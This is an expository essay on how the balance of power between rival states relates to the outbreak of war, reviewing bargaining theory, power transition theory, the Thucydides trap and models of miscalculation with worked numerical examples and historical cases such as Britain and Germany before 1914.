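# How differences in power between rival states relate to the outbreak of war

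## The question and the terms it needs

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether war is more likely between states of equal or unequal power. Writers of the balance-of-power school, such as Quincy Wright and Hans Morgenthau, hold that equality keeps the peace because it restrains both sides. Writers of the preponderance-of-power school, such as A. F. K. Organski and Geoffrey Blainey, hold that the clear superiority of one side keeps the peace. Organski reasoned that the stronger side gets what it wants without a fight, and the weaker side would be foolish to start one.

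In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, the political scientist Robert Powell (1996) compared the two arguments. He observed that as one state grows stronger, its rival becomes more willing to accept any given demand, which makes war less likely. But the stronger state also demands more, which makes war more likely. Each school stresses one of these effects, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

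Statistical studies have not settled the matter either. Among those that Powell listed, one found equality safer and two found preponderance safer. Another found equality safer in the nineteenth century and preponderance safer in the twentieth, and others found no significant relation. Almost thirty years later, according to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), scholars still have no consensus. Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, blamed the question, calling it "misshapen" because researchers had reduced two rich theories to a single comparison of measured capabilities and lost sight of geography and alliances. The dispute now also applies to advanced AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race to develop it could leave states unsure of the balance of power and afraid that rivals will overtake them.

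A third answer is a hypothesis that nobody has established and that deserves its own test. It holds that the risk of war is near zero when two rivals are equal in power, and highest when a wealthy state faces a stronger rival. The first part is a strong form of the balance-of-power view. The second is close to a result in *A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020). In that paper's basic model, the state with a reason to attack is the one whose military strength exceeds its share of the peacetime wealth.

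The relation in this hypothesis is *non-monotone*, meaning that it changes direction. On a graph of the risk of war against the power of the richer state relative to its rival, the line starts high on the left, where the richer state is much weaker. It drops to near zero in the middle, where the two are equal, and presumably climbs again on the right, where the richer state is much stronger, though not to its starting height. The lines for the older schools would also bend, forming a symmetrical valley for the balance-of-power school and a hill for the preponderance school. This hypothesis differs in having a lopsided valley, because the risk also depends on which state is stronger.

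So the word "non-monotone" tells readers little unless they also know where the high and low points are. *Jihad over Centuries* (2022), for instance, contains a model with a different non-monotone pattern, in which the chance of conflict between a rising power and a status quo power climbs until the rising power is moderately stronger, then drops sharply once it is much stronger.

### Power, parity and pairs of states

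*Power* means a state's capacity to win a war against a given rival. Powell writes it as p, the probability that the state wins if the two fight. Power in this sense is relative, so the same country might have a p of 0.9 against one neighbour and 0.2 against another.

Nobody can observe p, so researchers use stand-ins. The most common, according to Miles Williams's online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War*, is the Composite Indicator of National Capability. It is a country's share of the world total across six quantities: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population. A newer measure by Carroll and Kenkel, which Williams also describes, is closer to p because it uses a machine-learning model to predict from the same six quantities who would win.

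*Parity* is rough equality of power between two rivals, so p is near 0.5. *Preponderance* is a large advantage for one of them, so p is near 0 or 1. Both are matters of degree. Some researchers measure the whole scale with one ratio, which *Asymmetry, Parity, and (Civil) War* defines as the weaker side's capabilities divided by the stronger side's. It runs from near 0 at extreme asymmetry to 1 at parity. The ratio is poorly suited to the second part of the hypothesis, because it shows how unequal two states are but not whether the richer one is the weaker one.

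A *dyad* is a pair of states, and *onset* is the start of a war or armed dispute, as distinct from its length or severity. In most statistical work on the question, each row of the data is one dyad in one year, and the outcome is 1 if a war begins that year and 0 if not. *Relax, Tensors Are Here* (2015) puts the size of such a data set at about 1.5 million observations, or half that if the researcher ignores the order of the two states.

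Ignoring the order of the states in a pair can change the result, as Williams shows with data on armed confrontations from 1816 to 2014. When the order counted, so that the data recorded who started each confrontation, the more powerful state was more likely to start one. When the order was ignored, more unequal pairs were less likely to have a confrontation at all. Williams takes the first result as support for the balance-of-power school and the second as support for its main rival, and admits not knowing why they differ. The two results may be compatible, since unequal pairs could fight less often even if the stronger state starts most of the fights that occur. In both analyses, the power ratio made a negligible difference to the predicted chance of conflict.

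Arguments about power and war also conflate three things. The first is the *level* of the power gap, measured here by the probability p that state A would beat state B. The second is the *direction of change*. If p is 0.7 now, A may be rising from 0.5 ten years ago or falling from 0.9. The third is the *mismatch* between A's power and what it already holds. A's *status quo share*, q, is the fraction of the disputed wealth, territory or influence that it holds now, and the mismatch is the gap between p and q. If p and q are both 0.7, a war would on average give A what it already has, minus the losses from fighting. If p is 0.7 but q is 0.2, A has a lot to gain.

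Different theories address different items in this list. The balance-of-power school is mostly concerned with the level. Power transition theory is mostly about change, because it holds that the danger comes from a dissatisfied challenger catching up with the leading state. Powell says explicitly that his model holds p fixed and that the effect of shifts in power over time is a separate problem. Evidence that rising states are dangerous therefore doesn't show that equality is dangerous, even though a rising state must pass through equality on its way up.

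The two parts of the hypothesis can conflict when wealth and power are distributed differently. If two states are equal in power but one holds nine-tenths of the wealth, the first part implies that they are safe. Yet the poorer state has a tenth of the wealth in peace and an even chance of winning all of it in war, and the second part treats that kind of temptation as dangerous. In Powell's model, parity is the safest arrangement only if the two states also divide the benefits equally.

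### Why war needs explaining

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that an explanation of war has to show what stopped the two sides from making a deal beforehand. War is costly to both sides, so whatever settlement it ends in, both states would have done better to adopt that settlement at the start and avoid the loss of life and money. This is true even when the costs are small, and even when the winner thinks the prize was worth them. It is therefore not enough to say that a strong state wanted something a weak state had and took it.

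Some explanations of war do not assume that states act rationally in their own interest. Leaders may be irrational, or they may enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon thought such causes important but set them aside to see whether states that weigh the losses properly could still end up fighting. For such states, several familiar explanations are incomplete. The absence of a world government explains why nothing stops a state from using force, but not why force would be better than a bargain. It is also not enough to say that each side expects to gain more from war than it loses, or that a declining state has reason to strike a rising one. In both cases, some agreement should still leave the two sides better off than fighting.

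This way of thinking now dominates the field. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) say it replaced an older approach, in which analysts found the motive for a war and treated it as a sufficient explanation.

### The bargaining range

A small example shows why a bargain should exist. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide however they like. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.7, the winner takes everything, and each side suffers losses worth 0.1. On average A gets 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, and B gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A therefore prefers any peaceful share above 0.6. B prefers any division that leaves it more than 0.2, and so gives A less than 0.8. Every division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better than war for both of them.

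Fearon calls this interval the *bargaining range*. In general it runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the two states' costs of war, so its width is the sum of those costs. In effect, the states bargain over who keeps the savings from not fighting.

Now change the balance of power and leave the costs alone:

| A's chance of winning (p) | A's expected return from war | B's expected return from war | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
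|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.85 to 1 |

The range moves upward as A grows stronger, but it does not disappear. It is a little narrower in the last row only because A cannot receive more than the whole prize. Fearon proved that some such range exists however unequal the odds, so inequality alone does not explain war. A weak state gets a worse deal than a strong one, but a bad deal is still better for it than a lost war. The range is also no wider at parity than at 0.7, so equality alone gives no special protection against war, which is a difficulty for the balance-of-power school.

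Lake and Wan conclude from this logic that power affects who gains more in a settlement, but not the probability of war. The example shows only that a mutually acceptable deal exists, not that the states will find it. If something obstructs the bargaining, the obstruction might be worse at some values of p than at others. Formal models differ on whether the probability of war depends on the distribution of power. Powell reports that it did not in an earlier model of Fearon's, where one state presents the other with a take-it-or-leave-it demand. It does in Powell's own model, where the states trade offers.

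Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what the states stand to win. Even a mild war therefore has high costs, and leaves a wide range of acceptable deals, when the prize matters little to either side, while the same war has low costs when the prize is enormous. With costs of 0.01 each and p = 0.7, the shares for A that both states would accept run only from 0.69 to 0.71. A deal still exists, but the states have much less room for error in finding it.

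Fearon's result rests on a few assumptions. One is that the states like a certain half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thought few leaders had ever violated this assumption, with Hitler a possible exception. Another is that the states can divide the prize. They can often do this by compensating each other with money or concessions elsewhere, even when the prize itself seems indivisible, as the Spanish throne did in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Where states cannot make such deals, Fearon suspected that the obstacle was usually domestic politics and not the thing in dispute.

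The example also assumes that A's odds of winning are the same whoever strikes first. Suppose instead that A would win with probability 0.8 if it attacked and only 0.6 if B did. A will now refrain from attacking only if it gets more than 0.7, and B only if A gets less than 0.7, so no division satisfies both. The range closes because each state does better attacking than defending, not because the two are unequal. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often large enough to do this on their own, and noted that even the leaders of 1914, who believed strongly in the offensive, did not reason this way. More plausibly, such advantages narrow the range and make other obstacles harder to overcome.

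Fearon emphasized two such obstacles. One is *private information*, which means that each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff about them or conceal them to get a better deal. The other is the *commitment problem*, which means that a state may be unable to bind itself to keep a bargain after it grows strong enough to demand a better one.

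Neither obstacle explains much unless it is worse in some disputes than in others. States always have secrets, and no court enforces their promises, yet most disputes end without a war. Fearon conceded this, and left the task of identifying which circumstances, such as shifts in power, make these obstacles lead to war for more specific models. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, scholars may be able to rank pairs of states by their risk of war, but not predict which pair will fight.

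## Why a challenger catching up might bring war

Fearon left open the question of which circumstances lead states to fight, and power transition theory is an older answer to it. Organski introduced the theory in the textbook *World Politics* (1958) and later tested it with the political scientist Jacek Kugler. They held that a great war is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the international order catches up with the state at the top. The theory therefore predicts the most danger at or near parity, where the hypothesis predicts almost none.

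### From uneven growth to a challenge

Balance-of-power writers treated a state's own resources as more or less fixed, so they thought a state that wanted to become much stronger had to win allies or break up its rivals' alliances. In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler (1980) argued that the important changes happen inside countries. They held that a state's power comes from the size of its population, the productivity of its economy and its government's ability to mobilize people and money for national purposes. According to *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War* (Greve and Levy, 2017), most later researchers multiply the three together, so that power equals GDP times a measure of political capacity.

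Countries industrialize at different times, so their power grows unevenly. A populous country with little industry has only potential power. It grows quickly while it industrializes, then reaches what Organski and Kugler call power maturity. Around 1980, they placed India and Indonesia near the start of this path, China and Brazil partway along, and the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union near the end. A large country that starts late can therefore overtake a smaller one that started early, without winning a battle or gaining an ally.

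Organski pictured the world's states as a pyramid, with the dominant state at the top, the other great powers just below it, and weaker states further down. The dominant state sets up political and economic arrangements that suit it, and the states that support them share the benefits. A country that becomes powerful later had no part in making these arrangements, and the benefits have already been divided up. The dominant state and its friends will usually give it only a small share. But it has grown fast and expects to keep growing, so it sees no reason to accept a lesser position.

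A state will challenge the order only if it is dissatisfied with it and strong enough to try to change it. Power transition theorists usually say parity begins when the challenger reaches 80% of the dominant state's power. Some of them treat parity and dissatisfaction as necessary conditions for a major war, while others say only that the two together make it much more likely. As Greve and Levy point out, none of these theorists says what conditions would be sufficient. A peaceful transition therefore doesn't refute the theory.

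The bargaining example from the previous section can show why the theory needs both conditions. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined power, so a challenger with 40% of the leader's power wins with probability 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.29. Each side again loses 0.1 by fighting.

| Challenger's power as a share of the leader's | Challenger's chance of winning (p) | Challenger's expected return from war |
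|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 120% | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A challenger whose status quo share of the prize is 0.3 has nothing to gain from war when it has 40% of the leader's power, but has something to gain at 80%. A challenger that holds half the prize gains nothing from war in any of these rows, even after overtaking the leader.

The numbers so far fit the theory, but they give no reason to expect war at parity in particular. If the challenger's share were only 0.15, it would gain from war once it had more than a third of the leader's power, long before parity. Even when the challenger has 80% of the leader's power, a deal is still possible. The leader expects 0.46 from a war, so it would do better to give the challenger any share up to 0.54, and the challenger would accept anything above 0.34. Organski and Kugler observe that dominant states are usually unwilling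 to make such concessions, but that observation doesn't explain why.

Kim and Morrow (1992) argue in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that if both sides can see a shift coming, the challenger should demand a little more whenever it gains strength, and the leader should grant it. Grievances would then never build up and become a reason for a great war. They also argue that a predictable shift should have the same effect on demands whether it brings the challenger to 70%, 100% or 130% of the leader's power.

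In one formal model, the outbreak of war depends on how each side values the changing risk of war. A rising state becomes more willing to fight as it grows more tolerant of risk and more dissatisfied, and as the expected losses from war fall. Tolerance of risk matters because Fearon's proof that there is a bargain both sides prefer to war doesn't cover a challenger that likes to gamble, however strong or weak it is.

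### Counting the wars

Organski and Kugler tested the theory on the great powers from 1860 to 1975. They measured power by national output and divided the years into periods of roughly two decades. In each period they paired off the *contenders*, meaning the strongest states, and sorted the pairs into three groups: unequal, equal without overtaking, and equal with one state overtaking the other. They checked which pairs had fought each other in the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War or one of the two world wars. There were only twenty pairs. Five fought, and in all five one state had been overtaking the other.

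In *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, Houweling and Siccama (1988) raised serious objections to the procedure and repeated the test with different power estimates. They counted any war with a major power on each side. They also divided 1816–1975 into eight periods of roughly equal length, so that the choice of dates could not favour a result. *Escalation to world war* (Houweling and Siccama, 1992) gives the full counts. A pair counts as equal if the two states' shares of total capabilities differed by 20% or less. The table shows how many pairs in each group fought.

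| Test | Unequal | Equal, no overtaking | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organski and Kugler, contenders | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 10 |
| Houweling and Siccama, three or four strongest states | 2 of 12 | 1 of 7 | 8 of 17 |
| Houweling and Siccama, all major powers | 17 of 75 | 4 of 18 | 12 of 26 |

In every row, about half of the overtaking pairs fought. Among all major powers, that is roughly twice the rate for the other pairs. Organski and Kugler had found a significant link only among the contenders, so the last row extends their result to all major powers.

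The middle column matters more for the hypothesis because it shows equal pairs without overtaking. Among all major powers, 22% of these pairs went to war, against 23% of the unequal pairs, so equality alone made almost no difference. The risk of war was associated with the direction in which the power gap was changing rather than with its size.

These figures are a small base for any statistical rule, because the eleven warring pairs among the strongest states come from only five wars: the Crimean War, the Franco-Prussian War, the two world wars and the Korean War. Pairs from the same war are also hardly independent. Germany's war with Britain in 1914, for example, grew out of its war with France and Russia. Houweling and Siccama say they report significance tests only so that others can compare results, because they studied every case and not a sample.

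Their definition of overtaking is also broad, since a state that joins the list of major powers with a higher score than an existing member counts as having overtaken it. China joined in 1950, the year it went to war in Korea, and the Korean War seems to account for two of the eight warring pairs in the overtaking column. But China was a poor country in 1950 and had not slowly out-produced the United States.

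The political scientist Charles Doran proposed a rival explanation, that states go to war at turning points in their own power, when a long rise slows or a decline begins, whether or not they are overtaking another state. In Houweling and Siccama's figures for the strongest states, eleven of twenty cases with such a turning point led to war and none of the sixteen cases without one did, which is a clearer split than overtaking produces.

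### What makes a challenger dissatisfied

None of these counts measures dissatisfaction, which is half of the theory. Researchers have found dissatisfaction much harder to observe than power. They need evidence of it from before the fighting, because the theory explains nothing if they call a challenger dissatisfied only because it went to war.

Some researchers judge whether a challenger is satisfied with the existing order by comparing its alliances with the leader's. If the two have allied with the same states, the challenger is probably satisfied. Greve and Levy accept that similar alliances may indicate satisfaction, but deny that different ones show dissatisfaction, because states with strong common interests may not bother with a treaty. Other researchers use the interest rate a government pays, on the theory that a state can't develop if it can't borrow cheaply, and will resent the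 order as a result. But lenders also charge more when they expect a war, and satisfied states can end up in one too.

Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War*, argued that parity gives the challenger an opportunity, and that an extraordinary military build-up, larger than the dominant state's, reveals its willingness to use it. They found strong support for a link between this combination and war among the major powers and among some minor ones. Researchers can date and measure a build-up before a war starts. But a satisfied state will also arm if its neighbour does, as Greve and Levy note. Any state that expects to be attacked also has good reason to arm, so a build-up may show that war is coming without showing which state wanted it.

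Lemke and Werner included minor powers by extending the theory to local hierarchies, in which a regional power plays the part of the dominant state. To decide which states belonged to the same hierarchy, they estimated how far each could project its power, allowing for distance and for how many miles a day an army could travel over the terrain. *Regions of War and Peace* (Lemke 2002) applied the idea to Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America. Parity and dissatisfaction were associated with war in all four regions, though the size of the effect varied. The boundaries between hierarchies are hard to draw. Fogg's master's thesis, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (2009), notes that the Himalayas put China and India in separate hierarchies, yet the two fought in 1962.

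Sample (2018), in *Power, Wealth, and Satisfaction*, asks why growth leaves some rising states dissatisfied and others content. Growth gives a state the power to challenge the international order, but it also brings wealth, which gives the state a reason to like that order. Earlier work had mixed these two effects. Sample separates them and adds territorial disputes between particular neighbours as another source of dissatisfaction. Data on pairs of states from 1950 to 2001 strongly supported both ideas. If Sample is right, the rising state to worry about is one whose power has outgrown its wealth. This is roughly the kind of rival described in the second part of the hypothesis, a strong state facing a richer one.

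Historians can sometimes find out directly what leaders wanted, as Greve and Levy did for the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–1895. Japan resented its place in an East Asian order that China dominated, wanted Western states to recognize it as a great power, and saw Chinese control of Korea as a threat. Several earlier crises over Korea had passed without war, and Japan chose to fight only after it had reached parity with China. Although this is a single case, it is good evidence for the theory because Japan's dissatisfaction is on record and began years before it had the opportunity to act.

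### Who attacks, and when

Organski expected the challenger to start the war while it was still weaker than the leader. This is consistent with the 80% threshold for parity, because a state with 85% of the leader's power has reached parity but is still behind. By 1980, however, Organski and Kugler thought the challenger attacks after overtaking the leader.

Greve and Levy point out an obvious flaw in the original version. A challenger that attacks early will probably lose, so if it expects to keep growing, it should wait. In the table of the challenger's expected returns, waiting until its power rises from 80% to 120% of the leader's increases its return from 0.34 to 0.45. The leader can make the same calculation and may prefer to start a preventive war while it still has the advantage. By this reasoning, the declining state is more likely to attack, and the most dangerous time is before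 parity rather than at it.

The evidence is limited but tends to contradict Organski. Fogg examined nearly all pairs of states from 1821 to 2001 and found that the dissatisfied state does not usually provoke the war, and that faster transitions carry a higher risk of war. According to Fogg, Lemke holds that the rising state usually provokes the war even when the other side declares it. Lemke may be right, but "provokes" is broad enough to cover almost any sequence of events.

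Houweling and Siccama's counts can't show whether an overtaking came before or after a war, because they record only that both fell within the same twenty years or so. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, began in 1870, within the period from 1856 to 1875, so the count alone doesn't show whether Germany passed France before or after fighting it. They concede that their design is "rather primitive" in this respect and that no theory specifies how quickly states should respond to a shift in power.

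DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, reviewed power transition research as a whole by the standards of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a healthy research programme makes new predictions while a degenerating one only adjusts its theory to explain away failures. They judged the research largely healthy and counted its extension to regional hierarchies in its favour. But they saw signs of degeneration in how it treats who starts these wars, when, and through what causal mechanism.

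### Britain and Germany before 1914

According to Xinru Ma and David Kang's *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024), scholars of power transition have written more about Britain and Germany than about any other pair. Many facts of the case fit the theory. Germany became a single state only in 1871, when Britain already had a world empire and the largest navy. It industrialized quickly and, by Houweling and Siccama's figures, passed Britain between 1896 and 1914, when Britain's share of the great powers' capabilities fell to its lowest point since 1816. From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet to rival Britain's, and its leaders spoke openly of wanting a larger place in the world before the two countries went to war in 1914.

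How Britain and Germany went to war fits the theory less well. Britain declared war on Germany after German troops entered Belgium. Organski and Kugler wrote that satisfied powers do not fight, but Greve and Levy list Britain in 1914 among the exceptions. Satisfied states sometimes fight because another state's attack leaves them little choice.

The war also started between two other states, when Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Kim and Morrow believe this is typical. They argue that no government begins a war it expects to be long and bloody, so a power transition can't directly cause a great war. It can cause a small war, which grows when other powers have their own reasons to join.

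Houweling and Siccama explain how a small war spread in 1914 by comparing it with a scare in 1875, when Britain and Russia firmly warned Germany against expanding at France's expense. In July 1914 Britain waited instead, fearing that a promise to fight would embolden France and Russia and that a promise to stay out would embolden Germany. When power is spread evenly among many states, they suggest, no state is strong enough to stop a local conflict.

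Germany was rising relative to Britain but declining relative to Russia, whose army and railways were improving fast. German leaders worried a great deal about Russia, and Fogg cites Germany's declaration of war on Russia as a possible preventive war. If fear of Russia drove the decision, war came when power transition theory predicted, but largely for another reason.

The United States is the hardest case for power transition theory. It had passed Britain in total output decades before 1914, and by 1913 its economy was more than twice as large as Britain's, while Germany's was only slightly larger than Britain's. By GDP, then, the United States was the most powerful state in 1914, not Britain. It had also overtaken Britain without a war between them. Power transition theorists say that the United States was satisfied with the British-led order, which is plausible given how much the two countries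 traded and had in common. But they need evidence of that satisfaction other than the peace itself.

Kim and Morrow found that they had to include support from allies when measuring a state's capabilities. Declining states tend to look for allies, so a challenger may overtake them later than a comparison of the two economies suggests. Britain, for example, had drawn close to France and Russia by 1907. Germany had overtaken Britain, but not the three countries combined.

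### Few cases, and doubts about cause and effect

With so few wars, a theorist can explain away most of the exceptions. Houweling and Siccama counted twenty instances of a leading state taking part in a transition, and in fourteen of them the state went to war with another leading power. They attributed five of the six peaceful instances to the Holy Alliance of the early nineteenth century and to nuclear deterrence. The sixth was Russia between 1856 and 1875, which had just ended a war and then had unrest at home. These explanations are reasonable, but they were made after the outcomes were known, and nobody checked the fourteen cases of war as carefully for other causes.

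The choice of power measure also affects which pairs of states count as transitions. The Composite Indicator of National Capability overstates the power of large, poor countries with big armies. By that measure, the Soviet Union passed the United States during the Cold War, though it never did in GDP. Indra de Soysa, John Oneal and Yong-Hee Park (1997) therefore ran the test with both measures. Fogg reads their work as support for the theory under alternative measures, but a theory that depends on when one state overtakes another is still vulnerable if two standard measures differ on whether that happened.

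Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reject nearly every step of the argument. They find that the European and international systems have almost never had a dominant state able to arrange the system to suit itself. Transitions are rare, seldom result from differences in economic growth, and have mostly been peaceful. When a transition and a war occur together, the war more often causes the transition, by ruining one state and leaving another the strongest. The wars that rising and dominant states fight are not mainly attempts to defend or revise the international order.

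The claim about reversed causation is the most damaging of these, since a count based on long periods can't rule out that the war caused the overtaking. But it doesn't apply to the world wars. Houweling and Siccama's periods end in 1914 and 1939, so the overtakings they record in those periods can't have resulted from the fighting that followed.

Lebow's objection about motives may conflict less with power transition theory than it appears to. Using a data set of wars since 1648, Lebow concludes in *The Past and Future of War* that rising and leading states have fought mostly over standing, meaning their rank and reputation, and seldom for security or material gain. Lebow counts this against the theory, but Greve and Levy treat resentment over status as a form of the dissatisfaction that Organski described. Japan in 1894, the case they study, would fit either account.

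### The Thucydides trap

The best-known version of the argument outside academia is in *Destined for War* (2017), by the political scientist Graham Allison. The book takes a phrase from the Greek historian Thucydides, who wrote that the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta made war inevitable. Allison collected sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, twelve of which ended in war. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990.

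Twelve out of sixteen is 75%, well above the 46% that Houweling and Siccama found for overtaking pairs. Most of the difference probably comes from how the cases were chosen, because historians remember rivalries that ended in great wars and can easily miss quiet transitions. Lebow and Valentino, using a different definition, found that most transitions were peaceful.

Allison's list also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether great powers fight more often when one is catching up than when neither is. In Houweling and Siccama's data, 21 of 93 pairs (23%) fought when neither was catching up. A fair estimate of the effect is the gap between that 23% and the 46% for pairs in which one was catching up, which is large but much smaller than 75% alone would suggest.

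Some of the cases are doubtful too. Allison includes Japan and the United States in 1941, when Japan's economy was less than a third the size of America's, far below the 80% that power transition theorists require. Another case sets Germany against Britain, France and the Soviet Union together before the Second World War, and splitting it into separate pairs would change the total. Ma and Kang object that scholars in this field have drawn nearly all their cases from Europe since the 1820s, and so expect transitions to cause war everywhere. The political scientist Steve Chan worries that leaders who believe structural forces make war inevitable may overlook ways to avoid it.

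### Where the theory and the hypothesis collide

Power transition theory and the hypothesis disagree most about a dissatisfied rising state with between 80% and 100% of the leader's power. If the odds follow the ratio of power, its chance of winning is between 0.44 and 0.5. The theory puts the risk of war near its peak in this range, while the hypothesis puts it near zero. The counts favour the theory, because 12 wars among 26 overtaking pairs is far above zero. They don't prove that the wars came at the moment of parity, since a pair could reach equal power early in a period and fight when one side was well ahead.

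The hypothesis does better for equals whose relative power is stable. None of the six such pairs in Organski and Kugler's data fought. Houweling and Siccama found 4 wars among 18 such pairs, but only 1 among 10 when they tightened the definition of equality from a 20% difference to 10%. The risk of war between stable equals may be low, but these samples are far too small to establish that. Even if it is low, that would offer little reassurance to a leader whose rival is catching up, because the relative power of those two states is changing as they approach equality.

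If the challenger overtakes the old leader and keeps pulling ahead while the old leader still holds most of the benefits, the mismatch between power and benefits grows. Under the hypothesis, the risk of war grows with it. Organski and Kugler expect inequality to be peaceful when the satisfied side is stronger. They say much less about a dissatisfied state that is already much stronger than a state that holds more of the benefits, which is the most dangerous case under the hypothesis.

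## Whether equal power deters or invites miscalculation

Power transition theorists blame war on one rival catching up with the other. An older dispute is about the effect of equal power itself, whether or not the balance is shifting. Some scholars think equal rivals restrain each other, while others think they are the most likely to misjudge how a war would end, because each has some reason to believe it would win.

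### Restraint between equals

The argument for parity is that when neither side can count on an easy victory, neither can threaten war very convincingly, so both moderate their demands. Powell quotes Arnold Wolfers, who thought that a balance restraining every state might serve peace better in the long run than the dominance of one state, even one with a peaceful reputation.

Several of these claims apply to two states on their own. Quincy Wright expected a world of only two states to be very unstable unless they were nearly equal in power, or their borders were far apart or hard to cross. John Mearsheimer holds that great powers are more peaceful the more equal they are, whether a system has two of them or several. If they are right, the first part of the hypothesis is well supported.

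Another argument for equality, which Wright also made, depends on alliances. If one of five equally strong states tries to dominate the rest, the other four can combine against it with four times its power. If one state starts with half of all the power, the other four together can only match it. An even distribution therefore gives the other states more ways to block an aggressor. But the argument holds only if there are at least three states and the others join forces, so it gives no reason to expect peace between two isolated rivals.

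The argument about restraint is also incomplete. Moderate demands alone don't make war less likely, because a stronger state asks for more but its rival is also willing to give up more. Powell points out that if the two states know each other's strength and costs of fighting, bargaining never breaks down, whatever the balance of power.

The case for parity is stronger if wars between equals are longer and bloodier. If each side's costs rise from 0.1 to 0.2 at parity, the range of acceptable deals widens from 0.4–0.6 to 0.3–0.7, which leaves more room for mistakes. This is plausible, but it means that equality helps prevent war only by raising its expected cost.

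### Why equals might misjudge each other

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength. If one is clearly stronger, both can see who would win, and the weaker state gives way. If they are nearly equal, each can persuade itself that it would win. On this view, fighting is a destructive way to settle the disagreement. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) builds a model on the same idea, in which a war ends once the two sides have learned enough about each other from battles and offers.

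Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and each puts its own chance of winning a war at 65% and its cost of fighting at 0.1. Each then expects 0.55 from war, and no division of the prize can give both that much. In general, no deal is acceptable to both states when the sum of their estimates exceeds 1 by more than the combined costs of war.

This rule applies whether or not the states are equally powerful. If the stronger state correctly puts its chance of winning at 90% and the weaker one wrongly puts its own at 40%, the disagreement is just as large and a deal is just as impossible. Blainey's argument therefore needs a further reason to think that states misjudge their chances more against equal rivals than against unequal ones.

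Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, models a state that makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing what its rival expects to get from fighting. Reed concludes that this uncertainty is greatest near parity, which makes conflict more likely there, and reports that the data fit this conclusion.

A numerical example shows how uncertainty about a rival's strength can lead to war. States A and B are dividing something worth 1, and each would lose 0.10 by fighting. A thinks B is about as strong as itself, but B is equally likely to be half as strong or twice as strong, so A's chance of winning is either two-thirds or one-third. If A offers B 0.57, B will accept even if it is strong, and A keeps 0.43. If A offers only 0.23, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.77, but a strong B fights and A gets 0.23 on average. The lower offer is therefore worth 0.50 to A on average, compared with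 0.43 for the higher one. A makes the lower offer, and the chance of war is one-half.

If A is instead nine times as strong as its best estimate of B, with the same doubt about whether B is half or twice as strong as it looks, A's chance of winning is between 0.82 and 0.95. A safe offer leaves A with 0.92, while a tough one is worth only 0.86 on average, so A makes the safe offer and there is no war. A is equally unsure about B's forces in both cases, but the doubt affects the outcome much more when the two are equal. Here, A makes the tough offer only if the gap between its best and worst odds is larger than the combined costs of war, which are 0.2. The gap is 0.33 at parity and 0.13 at nine to one.

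The finding that parity is dangerous depends partly on what the modeller assumes states are unsure of. Fey and Ramsay (2011) note that some scholars, such as Fearon, have used this kind of model with uncertainty about the costs of war, and others, such as Reed, with uncertainty about who would win. In the example, parity has no special danger if A knows the odds but doesn't know how much B minds losing soldiers. In Powell's model, too, both states know p and are unsure only about each other's willingness to fight. Real leaders are usually unsure about both the costs of war and who would win.

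States also create some of this uncertainty on purpose. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* models two states that start with no secrets from each other and choose how much to arm before they bargain. Across a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015), however, collects examples of leaders who easily and credibly revealed their strength. During difficult negotiations in 1887, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador Germany's secret treaty with Austria so that Russia would accept his terms. If showing strength is this easy, a state that would gain by it has little reason to let a rival underestimate it. But a plan for a surprise attack, unlike a treaty, is no longer useful once a rival has read it. Equal rivals are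 therefore more likely to misjudge each other when their strength depends on things that lose their value once revealed.

### When strength changes after the deal

A deal between evenly matched sides can also fail when neither has secrets. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) models a government and a rebel group dividing a country's resources. The government proposes a division. The rebels' strength then rises or falls by a random amount within known limits, perhaps because a neighbouring country helps them or some of their supporters stay at home. Both sides see the change, and either can reject the division and fight. The winner takes everything the war hasn't destroyed.

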